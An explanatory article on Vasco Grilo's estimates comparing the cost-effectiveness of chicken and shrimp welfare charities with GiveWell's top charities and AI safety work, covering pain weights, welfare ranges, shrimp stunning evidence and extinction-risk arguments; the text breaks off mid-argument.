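# Vasco Grilo's cost-effectiveness comparisons of animal welfare charities with AI safety and global health

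## Who Vasco Grilo is, what he compares, and in what units

Vasco Grilo is a researcher who estimates how much good different charities do per dollar. He publishes mainly on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to use evidence and arithmetic to work out where money and time help others most. His website lists a master's degree in aerospace engineering from Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, which he finished in 2021 with a thesis on sending a small satellite to a near-Earth object. An early biography, Giving What We Can's *Vasco Grilo*, describes him as a freelancer and a volunteer analyst at SoGive, a charity evaluator. On the Forum, he calls himself a "generalist quantitative researcher".

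Between 2022 and 2024, Grilo argued that campaigns for farmed chickens, and later a programme to stun shrimp before slaughter, do hundreds to tens of thousands of times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. The first of these estimates appeared in *Corporate campaigns for chicken welfare are 10,000 times as effective as GiveWell's...* (Grilo, 2022). He also came to doubt that reducing the risk of human extinction, including the risk from AI, is astronomically valuable. By 2026 he had changed his view of the animal charities. After trying to count the effects of farming on ants, mites, worms and other small soil animals, he wrote that he had "little idea" whether chicken welfare reforms raise or lower welfare overall, and that he favoured work to reduce that uncertainty.

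Grilo had changed his mind once before, about where to donate. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) reported that 78% of his donations up to June 2024 had gone to the Long-Term Future Fund, a donor fund that mainly supports AI safety work, and that he now thought the best opportunities were in animal welfare.

### What a dollar buys

A corporate campaign pressures companies to adopt an animal welfare standard. Groups such as The Humane League, which Grilo planned to support in mid-2024, negotiate with food companies and campaign publicly against those that refuse. In cage-free campaigns, they ask companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. In broiler campaigns, they ask for better conditions for chickens raised for meat and a switch to slower-growing breeds, which need about 56 days to reach the weight that conventional breeds reach in 42 to 47.

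A campaign's output is measured in chicken-years. One chicken-year is a year of one bird's life under the better standard, or the same total time spread across several short-lived birds. Grilo takes his figures from *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, which Saulius Šimčikas wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Šimčikas compared the number of birds affected with the campaigns' costs, including undercover investigations, research and administration, but excluding legislative campaigns and the later expense of making companies keep their promises. Grilo uses his averages of 15 chicken-years per dollar for broiler campaigns and 54 for cage-free campaigns.

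Those averages describe past campaigns, and Šimčikas warns that they do not show what an additional donated dollar would achieve. Donors deciding where to give want to know this marginal cost-effectiveness. To estimate it, Grilo (2024), in *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare*, divides the averages by five, because Open Philanthropy (the large funder now called Coefficient Giving) had judged the next farmed-animal grant to be about a fifth as cost-effective as Šimčikas's average. The result is 10.8 chicken-years per dollar for hens and 3 for broilers, roughly the whole lives of twenty broilers.

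For shrimp, by contrast, the money changes only how the animals die. Farmed shrimp commonly suffocate in air or go into a slurry of ice and water. The Humane Slaughter Initiative supplies producers with electrical stunners, which make the animals unconscious much faster. According to Shrimp Welfare Project's *Humane Slaughter Initiative*, the charity pays for the stunners and keeps ownership. The producer pays any freight and import duties and commits to stunning about 1,900 tonnes of shrimp a year. The shrimp buyer agrees to prioritize producers who stun.

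In the comments on Grilo (2024), *Cost-effectiveness of Shrimp Welfare Project's Humane Slaughter Initiative*, Aaron Boddy of the Shrimp Welfare Project said that one stunner cost $55,000 and that each producer had to commit to at least 120 million shrimp a year, which makes a little over 2,000 shrimp per dollar per year. Grants already covered salaries and travel until the end of 2026, so new donations would go to the stunning programme. Boddy also hoped that early adopters would lead the whole industry to adopt stunning, a benefit that the count of shrimp per machine leaves out. For the programme's past spending, Grilo uses a total of 15,000 shrimp per dollar, which is ten years at the earlier rate of about 1,500 per dollar per year. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Shrimp Welfare Project* gives an estimate of the same order, 10,000 animals per dollar, and describes the uncertainty as very high.

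The benchmark for all of this is GiveWell's top charities. GiveWell evaluates global health programmes, and its top charities mostly prevent the deaths of young children. Grilo quotes its average costs per life saved for grants made in 2022 to 2024:

- $3,500 for Helen Keller Intl (vitamin A supplements)
- $4,000 for Malaria Consortium (preventive malaria medicine)
- $4,500 for New Incentives (small payments to parents who have their infants vaccinated)
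- $5,500 for the Against Malaria Foundation (bed nets)

His own benchmark is 0.00994 DALYs averted per dollar. A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is one year of healthy human life lost, so the benchmark is about $100 per healthy year saved. Open Philanthropy, in a passage Grilo cites, estimated that GiveWell's weight for a child's death corresponds to 51 lost years. At that rate, the benchmark is about $5,100 per child's life saved, which is within GiveWell's range.

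AI safety has no such unit of output. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for small, early projects: people moving into the field, technical research, and policy work. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) counts more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or roughly $40,000 each. In the same announcement, EA Funds expects most grants of this kind to achieve little or nothing and a few to do enough good to justify the rest. Donors hope to slightly reduce the chance of catastrophe, and nobody can count that reduction afterwards as they could count hens or nets. To put the fund on the same scale as the others, Grilo has to estimate both how much a dollar lowers the risk and how much the future is worth if people survive. The fund is now closing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) assigns about three quarters of the remaining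 money to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and the last quarter to the successor fund.

### The ethical premise

Grilo treats a hen living outside a cage, a child surviving to age five and a lower risk of extinction as amounts of the same thing. In a footnote to his June 2024 post, he names the view under which he ranks them, "expected total hedonistic utilitarianism", and says he strongly endorses it. Each of the four words adds a separate part of the view, and they are easiest to explain starting with the last.

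*Utilitarianism* is the view that we should improve everyone's well-being by as much as possible. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, breaks it into four elements. Consequentialism is the view that we should judge an act by its results, and welfarism is the view that only well-being counts among those results. Impartiality means that it doesn't matter whose well-being it is, and aggregationism means that we can add the gains and losses of different individuals into one sum.

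*Hedonistic* means that well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. In *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, Rosenqvist (2020) defines a right act as one that produces at least as much pleasure minus pain as any alternative available to the agent. On this view, knowledge, friendship and freedom matter only through how they make somebody feel. A chicken's pain therefore counts, even though the chicken has no long-term plans that could be frustrated.

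*Total* means summing welfare over everyone who ever lives, including those whose existence depends on the action being judged. Adding a happy life therefore increases the total, and adding a miserable one reduces it. Future people count, so extinction would mean losing all the good lives that might have followed. The number of farmed animals also matters, as well as how each of them is treated.

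To get an *expected* value, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. *Expected Utility Maximization* pictures each outcome as a skyscraper whose base is its probability and whose height is its value; the best action is the one whose skyline has the most volume, however that volume is spread. A donor who thinks this way need not be sure that shrimp feel anything, because a one-in-ten chance of sparing ten animals counts the same as sparing one for certain. A tiny cut in the risk of extinction can also count for a lot if the future is big enough, and many people who maximize expected value put AI safety first for that reason. Grilo agrees with maximizing expected value but disputes the numbers they use.

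The comparisons depend less on hedonism than it may seem, if Rethink Priorities is right. Its *Welfare Range Estimates* argues that rejecting hedonism might cut the figures for animals by about two thirds, but not by much more, since pleasure and pain also matter a great deal on most other theories of welfare. A ratio in the hundreds would still be well above one after such a cut. The comparisons are more sensitive to the assumption of impartiality. If someone holds that a chicken's pain counts for a thousandth of an equally intense human pain, simply because it is a chicken's, the same ratio falls below one. Rethink Priorities considers such views very hard to defend, and it may be right, but this is an ethical disagreement that better data on hens can't settle.

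### From hours of pain to DALYs

To convert a hen's suffering over a year into DALYs, Grilo starts with the time she spends in pain. He uses data from the Welfare Footprint Institute, a non-profit research group (his posts use its older name, the Welfare Footprint Project). Its co-founders explain the method in an Animal Charity Evaluators interview, Schuck and Alonso (2025), in *Monthly Spotlight*. The researchers describe how the animals live, work out which injuries, diseases and frustrations result and how common each is, and then estimate how long the animals spend at each intensity of suffering. "Pain" here means any unpleasant feeling, including hunger, fear and boredom.

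Welfare Footprint Institute researchers estimate hours of pain for an average animal, which may not match any real one. If a condition causes 10 hours of pain and 70% of a flock has it, they enter 7 hours for the average bird.

The table below describes four pain intensities, condensed from the Welfare Footprint Institute's *Pain Intensity Categories*. The Institute reports hours in each category. Grilo chose the weights in the third column, which he calls guesses at the trade-offs he would personally make. They measure each pain against a "practically maximally happy life", which he takes to be only slightly better than a fully healthy one.

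| Pain | What it does to the animal | Grilo's weight | Amount that cancels one day of a practically maximally happy life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annoying | The animal can ignore it most of the time; behaviour hardly changes | 0.1 | 10 days |
| Hurtful | It is on the animal's mind most of the time; eating and foraging go on, play mostly stops | 1 | 1 day |
| Disabling | It takes priority over nearly everything and leaves little room for enjoyment | 10 | 2.4 hours |
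| Excruciating | Unbearable even for seconds, as with scalding or severe burns | 100,000 | 0.864 seconds |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 10,000, a figure that doesn't follow from the Institute's definitions. Under those definitions, people in excruciating pain may choose death over enduring it, which supports a very large weight but doesn't establish whether it should be a thousand or a million.

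Multiplying hours by weights gives animal quality-adjusted life years (AQALYs). One AQALY is a year of practically maximally happy life for an animal of the given species, so it may represent far less happiness for a shrimp than for a hen or a person. The Institute's founders said in 2025 that they were still developing a way to handle such differences.

To compare welfare across species, Grilo uses Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare an animal can have per unit of time, expressed as a fraction of the same difference in humans. Nobody can measure this directly, so the researchers searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for more than a hundred traits that might go with more intense feeling, such as the ability to drop a habit that no longer brings a reward. They fed the findings into several models, combined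 the models by simulation, and scaled the results by the probability that each species feels anything. In the version Grilo used in 2024, the median welfare range is 0.332 for chickens and 0.031 for shrimp.

The figure of 0.332 compares how intense a chicken's and a human's experiences can be at a given moment. Rethink Priorities rejects reading it as "three chickens equal one person". The gap is wider over whole lives. For example, an animal with a welfare range of 0.5 that lives for 10 years has a sixteenth of the capacity for welfare of a human who lives for 80.

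An invented case shows how the pieces fit. Say a reform spares a hen, over one year, 380 hours of annoying pain, 100 hours of hurtful pain, 20 hours of disabling pain and 3.6 seconds (0.001 hours) of excruciating pain. Weighted, that is

380 × 0.1 + 100 × 1 + 20 × 10 + 0.001 × 100,000 = 38 + 100 + 200 + 100 = 438 hours.

A year has 8,760 hours, so the hen gains 438 / 8,760 = 0.05 AQALYs. Multiplying by the chicken's welfare range of 0.332 gives 0.0166 DALYs averted. If one dollar bought one such hen-year, the reform would be about 1.7 times as cost-effective as Grilo's benchmark for GiveWell's top charities. The 3.6 seconds contributed as much to this result as the 100 hours of hurtful pain.

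The same relief for a shrimp is worth 0.00155 DALYs, which is lower only because the shrimp's welfare range is smaller. The hen's figure is also very uncertain. Rethink Priorities calls its welfare range estimates placeholders, though the best available, and its estimate for chickens runs from 0.002 at the 5th percentile to 0.869 at the 95th. Over that range, the hen's improved year is worth between 0.0001 and 0.043 DALYs, and the dollar that paid for it does between 0.01 and about 4 times as much good as a dollar given to GiveWell's charities.

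## How the chicken and shrimp estimates are calculated, and what they depend on

In November 2024, before he began counting effects on soil animals, Grilo estimated what the next dollar given to a cage-free campaign achieves by multiplying five numbers:

54 × 1/5 × 1.36 × 0.332 × 0.94 ≈ 4.59 DALYs averted per dollar

The 54 is Šimčikas's average number of hen-years improved per dollar, and the 1/5 is Open Philanthropy's adjustment from the average dollar to the next one. Each hen-year improves by 1.36 AQALYs, which Grilo converts to DALYs by multiplying by the chicken's welfare range of 0.332. The 0.94 accounts for cage-free hens laying slightly fewer eggs, which means farmers need more hens for the same supply. Grilo averaged guesses from ChatGPT and Claude to get that number. He divides 4.59 by his benchmark of 0.00994 to estimate that cage-free campaigns are 462 times as cost-effective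 as GiveWell's top charities.

For broilers, the same steps give 15 × 1/5 × 2.11 × 0.332 × 0.795 = 1.67 DALYs per dollar, or 168 times the benchmark. The last factor is smaller here because slower-growing birds take longer to reach the same weight (44.5 / 56 = 0.795), so producing the same amount of meat requires more days of chicken life.

Most of the judgement goes into the figure of 1.36. The table shows how it is calculated from Grilo's 2024 weights and the Welfare Footprint Institute's hours of pain for a laying hen, which he listed in 2022.

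| Pain | Hours, caged | Hours, cage-free | Weight | Weighted and scaled up, caged | Weighted and scaled up, cage-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annoying | 6,721 | 2,077 | 0.1 | 1,008 | 260 |
| Hurtful | 4,054 | 1,742 | 1 | 6,082 | 2,177 |
| Disabling | 431 | 156 | 10 | 6,471 | 1,951 |
| Excruciating | 0.05 | 0.04 | 100,000 | 7,500 | 5,000 |

Cynthia Schuck-Paim, the Institute's research director, told Grilo that the published hours of pain leave out 17 welfare problems of laying hens and their breeders, and that counting them would add more hours for cages than for cage-free barns. Grilo guessed that the published figures capture two thirds of the pain in cages, so he multiplied the caged hours by 1.5. He multiplied the cage-free hours by 1.25, which is also a guess.

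He also counts the hens' pleasure, treating every waking hour without hurtful or worse pain as equal to an hour of practically maximally happy life. This is a generous assumption for caged hens. Over a life of about 490 days (the length that reproduces his published totals), a caged hen has about 1,100 such hours and a cage-free hen about 5,500. Subtracting pain from pleasure and dividing by the length of life gives −1.69 AQALYs per year for a caged hen and −0.33 for a cage-free hen, a difference of 1.36. On these numbers, a cage-free hen's life is still more bad than good, though Grilo thinks other reasonable assumptions could make it positive.

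Leaving out the multipliers of 1.5 and 1.25 would reduce the gain to 0.78 AQALYs and the final multiple to about 260. Grilo doesn't publish the 260 figure; it comes from rerunning his arithmetic. His own result drops from 462 to 161 if the hens leave furnished cages, which are roomier and have perches and nests, instead of conventional ones.

Under the estimate, a hen-year outside the cage is worth 0.45 DALYs, which implies that sparing a hen a little over two years in a cage is as good as a year of healthy human life.

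### The shrimp estimate

In *Cost-effectiveness of Shrimp Welfare Project's Humane Slaughter Initiative*, Grilo multiplies 15,000 shrimp helped per dollar by 0.0426 DALYs averted per shrimp to estimate that the initiative averts 639 DALYs per dollar. This is 64,300 times his benchmark and 139 times his figure for cage-free campaigns.

The 0.0426 is the shrimp's welfare range, 0.031, times 1.37 years of practically maximally happy shrimp life, which is a lot to weigh against a death that Grilo takes to last half an hour. He assumes that a shrimp suffocating in air spends 30 minutes in disabling pain and 7.6 minutes in excruciating pain, compared with half a second and an eighth of a second for a stunned shrimp. The 30 minutes is his figure for how long shrimp can survive out of water, although Aaron Boddy of the Shrimp Welfare Project has seen some alive after six hours. Nobody measured the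 7.6 minutes, which Grilo calculated by assuming that the ratio of excruciating to disabling pain in Rethink Priorities' estimates for death in ice slurry also holds in air.

Grilo has revised the post at least twice. The estimate in an early version was 433 DALYs per dollar, and it fell only to 431 when he cut the weight on disabling pain to a tenth of its old value. He later raised it to 639 because of a conversation with Boddy about how the shrimp would otherwise have died. Most of the producers already used ice slurry, but they typically dipped the crates for a few seconds, too briefly to kill the shrimp, which then suffocated or were crushed. Grilo therefore raised the share dying in air from 62.5% to 95%. This increased the estimate because, on his figures, sparing a shrimp from suffocation does 21 times as much good as sparing it from a proper ice slurry.

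If stunning one shrimp averts 0.0426 DALYs, stunning about 1,200 does as much good as saving a child's life. A commenter worked out a similar trade-off from the earlier version, and Grilo confirmed it.

### From 10,000 to 462

In 2022, Grilo estimated a far higher chicken multiple of 11,600, which he rounded to 10,000 in the title. That estimate covered hens and broilers together, with 88% of the weight on hens.

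Strangely, the gain per chicken-year hardly differs between the two estimates: 1.37 then and 1.36 in 2024, despite quite different pain weights. The fall came from elsewhere. The number of chicken-years per dollar went from 45.6 to 10.8, mostly because of the adjustment for marginal donations. The value of a chicken's healthy year relative to a human's went from 2.41 to 0.332. (A somewhat lower benchmark for GiveWell's charities pushed slightly the other way.)

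A weight of 2.41 would make a year of a chicken's life worth more than twice a year of a person's, but Grilo didn't think that was the most likely value. He had taken a very wide range guessed by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, from 0.00005 to 10, and multiplied it by an 80% chance that chickens matter morally, which came from a 2017 Open Philanthropy report. The median of the result is 0.018. The average, 2.41, is over a hundred times higher because a few very high values pull it up. The multiple is skewed in the same way. Its average was 11,600, but its median, which the title doesn't mention, was 39.

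An estimate of 15 DALYs per dollar, about 1,500 times the benchmark, came between the two. *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings*, a Forum post from October 2024, contrasted that 1,500 with a lower figure from Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities. A month later, Grilo's own figure was lower too. For hens, this was because he had reduced the weight on disabling pain from 100 to 10 after reading pain studies, in particular one by Wallenstein and colleagues from 1980, which suggested that disabling pain is 8 to 19 times as bad as annoying pain. He had previously assumed it was 1,000 times as bad. With the old weight, the new cage-free estimate would have been 8% higher than the previous one.

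### The weight on excruciating pain

The shrimp estimate depends mainly on the weight of 100,000 that Grilo gives to excruciating pain, which accounts for more than 99.9% of the suffering he attributes to a death in air. If the weight were 1,000, the estimate would be about 6.6 DALYs per dollar, or 670 times the benchmark instead of 64,300. The same change would lower cage-free campaigns from 462 times the benchmark to about 390, and broiler campaigns from 168 to about 87. Shrimp stunning would then be less than twice as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns, instead of 139 times as cost-effective. Grilo does not report the figures for a weight of 1,000, which are recalculated from his published inputs.

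MHR, a Forum writer, analysed the stunning programme in 2023, treating excruciating pain as 33 times as bad as hurtful pain, and found that stunning probably did less good per dollar than hen campaigns. In the comments on *Cost-effectiveness of Shrimp Welfare Project's Humane Slaughter Initiative*, MHR now thought 33 was at least ten times too low and noted that newer Rethink Priorities reports used a figure near 600, but was sceptical of the figure of 100,000.

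Grilo replied that, with a weight of 600, a day of healthy life would still be worth having if it included almost two and a half minutes of scalding or severe burning, and he doubted that anyone would agree. He added that people in such pain may kill themselves within seconds, giving up decades of life, whereas under his weight it takes over four hours of that pain to cancel 50 healthy years.

This is a fair challenge to a weight of 33 but weaker support for one of 100,000, because someone in agony may not be considering the next 50 years, and Grilo concedes that people might be better off holding out much longer than they do. He counts these weights among his most uncertain assumptions and would like surveys to test them. With Rethink Priorities' weights, he found stunning to be 49 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities.

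Another commenter, Henry Howard, objected that the uncertainty was too wide for the result to mean anything. Grilo answered that even if suffocation involved only disabling pain, stunning would still beat the benchmark by a factor of 1,360. That figure came from the version at the time, in which over a third of the shrimp came from ice slurry and were still counted as having excruciating pain. On the current inputs, the same test gives about 170, which is still large but shows how quickly the shrimp multiple shrinks when excruciating pain is removed.

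### Welfare ranges and the neuron exponent

Both estimates are proportional to the welfare range. In his later work, Grilo guesses the welfare range by taking the animal's neuron count as a fraction of the human count and raising that fraction to some power, which is simpler than Rethink Priorities' survey of traits.

welfare range = (animal's neurons / human neurons)^exponent

An animal with a hundredth of our neurons has a hundredth of our welfare range if the exponent is 1, a tenth if it is 0.5 (the value Grilo later preferred), and a ten-thousandth if it is 2. If the exponent is 0, every species has the same welfare range.

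Humans have about 86 billion neurons and chickens about 220 million, a chicken-to-human ratio of 0.0026. The table uses a rough figure of 100,000 for shrimp. At an exponent of 1, ten times as many neurons would multiply the shrimp result by ten. The multiples in the first row are Grilo's, and the rest are recalculations.

| Assumption | Cage-free | Broilers | Shrimp stunning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo's 2024 estimates | 462 | 168 | 64,300 |
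| Exponent 0.5 | 70 | 26 | 2,200 |
| Exponent 1 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Exponent 2 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.000003 |
| Exponent 0.5, and excruciating pain at 1,000 | 60 | 13 | 23 |

*(Multiples of the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's top charities.)*

At an exponent of 1, the enormous advantage nearly disappears, and at 2 the global health charities are far more cost-effective. In the last row, two fairly moderate changes together put hens ahead of shrimp. Rethink Priorities' median ranges correspond to exponents of only about 0.18 for chickens and 0.25 for shrimp, so anyone who accepts them is assuming that neuron counts matter rather little.

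Adam Shriver, writing for Rethink Priorities, examines three reasons for using neuron counts: they track intelligence, more neurons mean more consciousness, and an animal needs a minimum number of neurons to have the abilities that matter morally.

He finds the first doubtful because a brain's power depends on the connections between its neurons, how far apart they are and how fast they fire, as well as how many there are. Some of these factors favour small brains. Even if neuron counts did measure intelligence, it isn't obvious that a more intelligent animal feels more. Children do worse on tests than adults, but we don't discount their pain. Intelligence may even blunt pain, since a person can tell herself that it will soon be over.

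On consciousness, brain studies have mixed results. One links greater pain sensitivity to a thicker cortex in a particular region, while others link more pain to less brain volume. As for minimum neuron counts, bees have very few neurons, yet they play, recognise objects across different senses and adapt flexibly to new problems. Shriver would rather test animals for such abilities directly and keep neuron counts as one factor among several.

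These arguments weaken the case for an exponent of 1 more than they weaken the general idea that smaller brains might feel less. Showing that neuron counts are a poor measure doesn't establish that 0.332 is a good exponent, and no experiment would identify the right one. Neuron counts also have a practical advantage. As one commenter on Shriver's post noted, you can find an estimate for almost any species, which is not true of the behavioural tests.

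### Past averages and the next dollar

The 54 and 15 chicken-years also depend on guesses. In his report for Rethink Priorities, Šimčikas expected companies to carry out cage-free promises for 48% to 84% of the hens covered. For broilers, his range was 1% to 94%, with an average of 24%. He thought a promise that companies keep would have an effect for between 4 and 36 years. All this assumed that campaigners would spend little on making companies comply. He didn't expect that to be true, so he was describing the campaigns' value "in a potential future that will probably not exist."

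In 2022, Grilo cited two pieces of evidence in response to concerns that additional donations would achieve less than earlier ones. Kieran Greig, who had surveyed the campaigning groups, thought they could use millions of dollars more per year. Šimčikas's newer estimate was 65 chicken-years per dollar for reforms in 2019 and 2020, so the campaigns had apparently not run out of reforms that were easy to win.

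The 2024 estimate is more conservative because it includes the factor of 1/5. That factor comes from a Forum comment by Emily Oehlsen of Open Philanthropy about the next opportunity in farmed animal welfare generally, not cage-free campaigns specifically, so it may be too low or too high for them. But if the other inputs are right, cage-free campaigns would fall to the level of GiveWell's charities only if the next dollar did less than a two-thousandth as much as Šimčikas's average. An error that large seems much less likely in this adjustment than in the welfare range.

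The adjustment matters more when comparing hens with shrimp, because Grilo applied it only to the hen estimate. His figure of 639 for the shrimp stunning programme is based on its past spending. Dividing that figure by five as well would make the programme about 28 times as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns, rather than 139 times. Boddy thinks new donations to the programme do more than past ones, partly because other grants already pay the salaries. Some commenters were uneasy about that reasoning, since the programme would not exist without its staff.

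### Whether stunning works

Grilo assumes that a stunned shrimp loses consciousness within a second and does not wake up. When he wrote, no published study had measured brain activity in shrimp after stunning. Somerville, Ellis and colleagues have since done so in *Behavioural and neurological profiles after electrical stunning and cold shock* (2026), which Coefficient Giving partly funded. They recorded from the brains of Pacific whiteleg shrimp, the main farmed species, and treated a shrimp as insensible once its brain activity fell below 10% of the normal level.

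Stunning followed by ice slurry worked best when the shock was strong and lasted 20 seconds. After weaker five-second shocks, many shrimp flipped their tails when they touched the ice, and the researchers could confirm insensibility only in those that did not. In their review *Towards 'humane' shrimp slaughter*, Blary, Reverchon-Billot and colleagues point out a more worrying result from the same experiment. Shrimp that received a weak shock and no ice lay still for minutes, but their brain activity returned to normal within about 20 seconds, so they might have felt everything without being able to show it.

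Ice slurry alone also brought brain activity below the threshold. This took 4 minutes at −2.5 °C, 9 minutes at 0 °C, and 28 minutes at 2.5 to 5 °C, where brain activity in one shrimp in five never fell that low. Blary and colleagues conclude that the benefit of stunning over a well-run slurry "remains ambiguous". They also point out that they recorded brain activity in only 31 animals, that nobody has shown that the 10% threshold marks a loss of consciousness, and that a tail flip may be only a reflex, since even a severed abdomen can do it.

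Shrimp Welfare Project disputes the comparison with a well-run slurry. It argues that farms in hot countries can rarely keep tonnes of shrimp below freezing point. Its own programme uses ice after the stunner to stop the animals from recovering. It cites a trial by Tesco and Hilton Seafood in Vietnam, in which stunning alone worked on more than 97% of shrimp and stunning plus ice worked on all of them. University of Stirling researchers who visited an Indian farm in April 2026 also recommended using both stunning and ice. Unlike the laboratory work, this evidence comes from real harvests, but it relies largely on the animals' behaviour. The charity acknowledges that a motionless shrimp may still be conscious, and it can't publish much of its field data because producers want confidentiality.

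Animal Charity Evaluators knew of these doubts when it recommended the charity in 2025. Its reviewers thought there was a small risk that stunning increases suffering, more likely because the machines are used poorly than because the method doesn't work in shrimp. They estimated that the programme prevents 48 "suffering-adjusted days" per dollar, each roughly a day of intense pain. Spread over 10,000 shrimp, that is about seven minutes per animal. The unit does not convert neatly into Grilo's, but the benefit appears far smaller than his 1.37 years of happiness per shrimp. The reviewers estimated that the charity's other main programme, which removes sludge from shrimp ponds, prevents 729 of these days per dollar. They gave both estimates only moderate weight.

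MHR's 2023 analysis allowed a one-in-three chance that stunning does not make shrimp unconscious. If the shrimp then die as they would have without it, Grilo's estimate of 639 falls by a third, which is a trivial change next to the effect of the pain weights. The comparison with ice slurry matters more. On Grilo's inputs, a proper slurry without a stunner would remove about 95% of the suffering of a death in air, because he assumes that it kills in under two minutes. If it takes nine minutes, as it did at 0 °C in the laboratory, the share is closer to three quarters. Farms that could use colder ice and leave the shrimp in it longer might therefore get most of the benefit he attributes to the stunners.

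## Why he ranks AI safety below animal welfare, and what his critics answer

In June 2024, Grilo gave two reasons for doubting the value of AI safety work. He thought humans were extremely unlikely to go extinct soon, and that preventing extinction over the next few decades would do almost nothing to make an astronomically good future more likely. You can accept either claim without the other. If the risk is tiny, there is little to prevent, however good the future might be. Even a large risk would matter mainly because of the people it would kill if surviving the next few decades hardly affects the distant future.

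### How likely extinction is

In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo guessed an extinction risk of one in ten million (10^-7) per year over the next ten years, or about one in a million for the decade. In comments the same month, he gave one in ten million for the whole decade, which is ten times lower.

Those comments are on *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* (Grilo, 2024), where he also explained some of his reasoning. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a yearly extinction risk of 10^-6. He estimates far lower risks for particular hazards, about 6 × 10^-12 per year for nuclear war and a few in a hundred trillion for asteroids or supervolcanoes. Most of his total comes from advanced AI, for which he offers a guess without a calculation. We can't learn much about the risk from AI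 from crater counts or how long mammal species last, because no species has built this technology before.

He also doubted that extinction through AI would end everything valuable, because he thought AI systems, or some combination of AI and humans, would very likely be suitable successors. Ariel Simnegar, a commenter, asked why we should expect that, since a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Grilo replied that he had no strong view on whether a future controlled by such a system would be as good as one controlled by humans.

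People who work on AI risk give much higher numbers, though usually for a broader event. At a summit for leaders in the field in February 2026, 59 attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Disempowerment includes futures in which people survive but lack control, and one respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10%. The respondents had also already decided that the risk deserved their attention.

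Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who guessed that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two estimates gives a roughly 9% chance of extinction, or 90,000 times Grilo's figure for a decade, although Greenblatt allows up to 300 years for the extinction to follow.

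Grilo's estimate of AI extinction risk is low, but some forecasters gave lower ones. In a forecasting tournament of specialists and people with strong forecasting records, estimates of the risk between 2023 and 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. If Grilo's yearly figure held until 2100, the total risk would be about eight in a million.

### The bet with Greg Colbourn

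In 2024, Greg Colbourn thought that artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo bet against him by sending €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn owes €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice. The bet is still open, and the payment is due in January 2028.

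Grilo could have put the money into shares instead, at an expected real return of about 5% a year. He calculated that the bet would beat this if he expected to receive at least 60% of the payment. Anyone who put the combined chance of extinction and non-payment below 40% should therefore have been willing to take his side. The bet shows that he rejects Colbourn's view, but not whether he thinks the risk is closer to one in ten or one in a million.

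Humanity's survival until the payment date won't settle much either. Colbourn gave it roughly even odds, so it is about twice as likely on Grilo's view as on Colbourn's. It would barely help to distinguish Grilo's view from that of someone who puts the risk of extinction over the same period at 5%, because that person also expects Colbourn to pay.

Commenters doubted that the bet's terms made financial sense for Colbourn, who could perhaps have borrowed more cheaply. He answered that he couldn't get a bank loan, that money for PauseAI was worth far more in 2024 than in 2028, and that he wanted to show how seriously he took the danger. One commenter worried about the last reason, because bets are weaker evidence of what people believe if they accept bad odds for publicity.

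### The calculation Grilo rejects

Even a small extinction risk can seem well worth reducing if the future is vast. Grilo illustrates the reasoning as follows:

2.17 × 10^-13 × 1.40 × 10^52 ≈ 3.04 × 10^39 lives saved per dollar

Grilo collected several people's views on how much existential risk a dollar must remove to be worth spending. The median is 2.17 × 10^-13, or about 0.02 percentage points per billion dollars. The other number is an average over possible futures containing between 10^23 and 10^54 lives. The upper end assumes that all the resources humanity could ever reach support digital people. He treats every power of ten in the range as equally likely, so the few largest determine the average.

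Multiplying these numbers assumes that a cut in extinction risk raises the value of the future by the same proportion. Grilo disputes this. Preventing extinction makes the least valuable futures less likely, but he expects nearly all of the probability they lose to move to futures that are only slightly better, such as one where the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. If a pen disappears from your desk while you are out for ten minutes, he points out, it is probably still in the house, and you shouldn't think it equally likely to be anywhere light could have reached in that time.

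Grilo calls this pattern "rapid diminution", a term from the philosopher David Thorstad. As Grilo uses the term, it means that the difference an intervention makes to the probability of a future shrinks quickly as that future gets more valuable. He illustrates it with exponential decay. If the added probability of a future worth *v* lives is proportional to e^-v, the added value is proportional to *v* × e^-v. At 1.40 × 10^52 lives, this product is so close to zero that its first nonzero digit comes after about 6 × 10^51 decimal places.

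Exponential decay gives a negligible result at almost any speed, but other shapes don't. Grilo concedes in the comments that if a risk is all-or-nothing, spreading the rescued probability evenly across the powers of ten is more natural, and that this makes reducing the risk astronomically cost-effective. But he thinks real risks are continuous in their timing and scope. So a lot depends on whether dangerous AI is a danger humanity gets through once or one it can only postpone.

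### What happens after survival

Toby Crisford, a commenter, put the main objection into a short formula. Let *p* be the chance of extinction next year and *U* the expected value of the future if we survive the year. Leaving aside the value of the year itself, the future is worth

(1 − p) × U

and cutting *p* by some amount *dp* adds *dp* × *U*. If *U* is astronomically large and *dp* isn't astronomically small, the gain is astronomical too.

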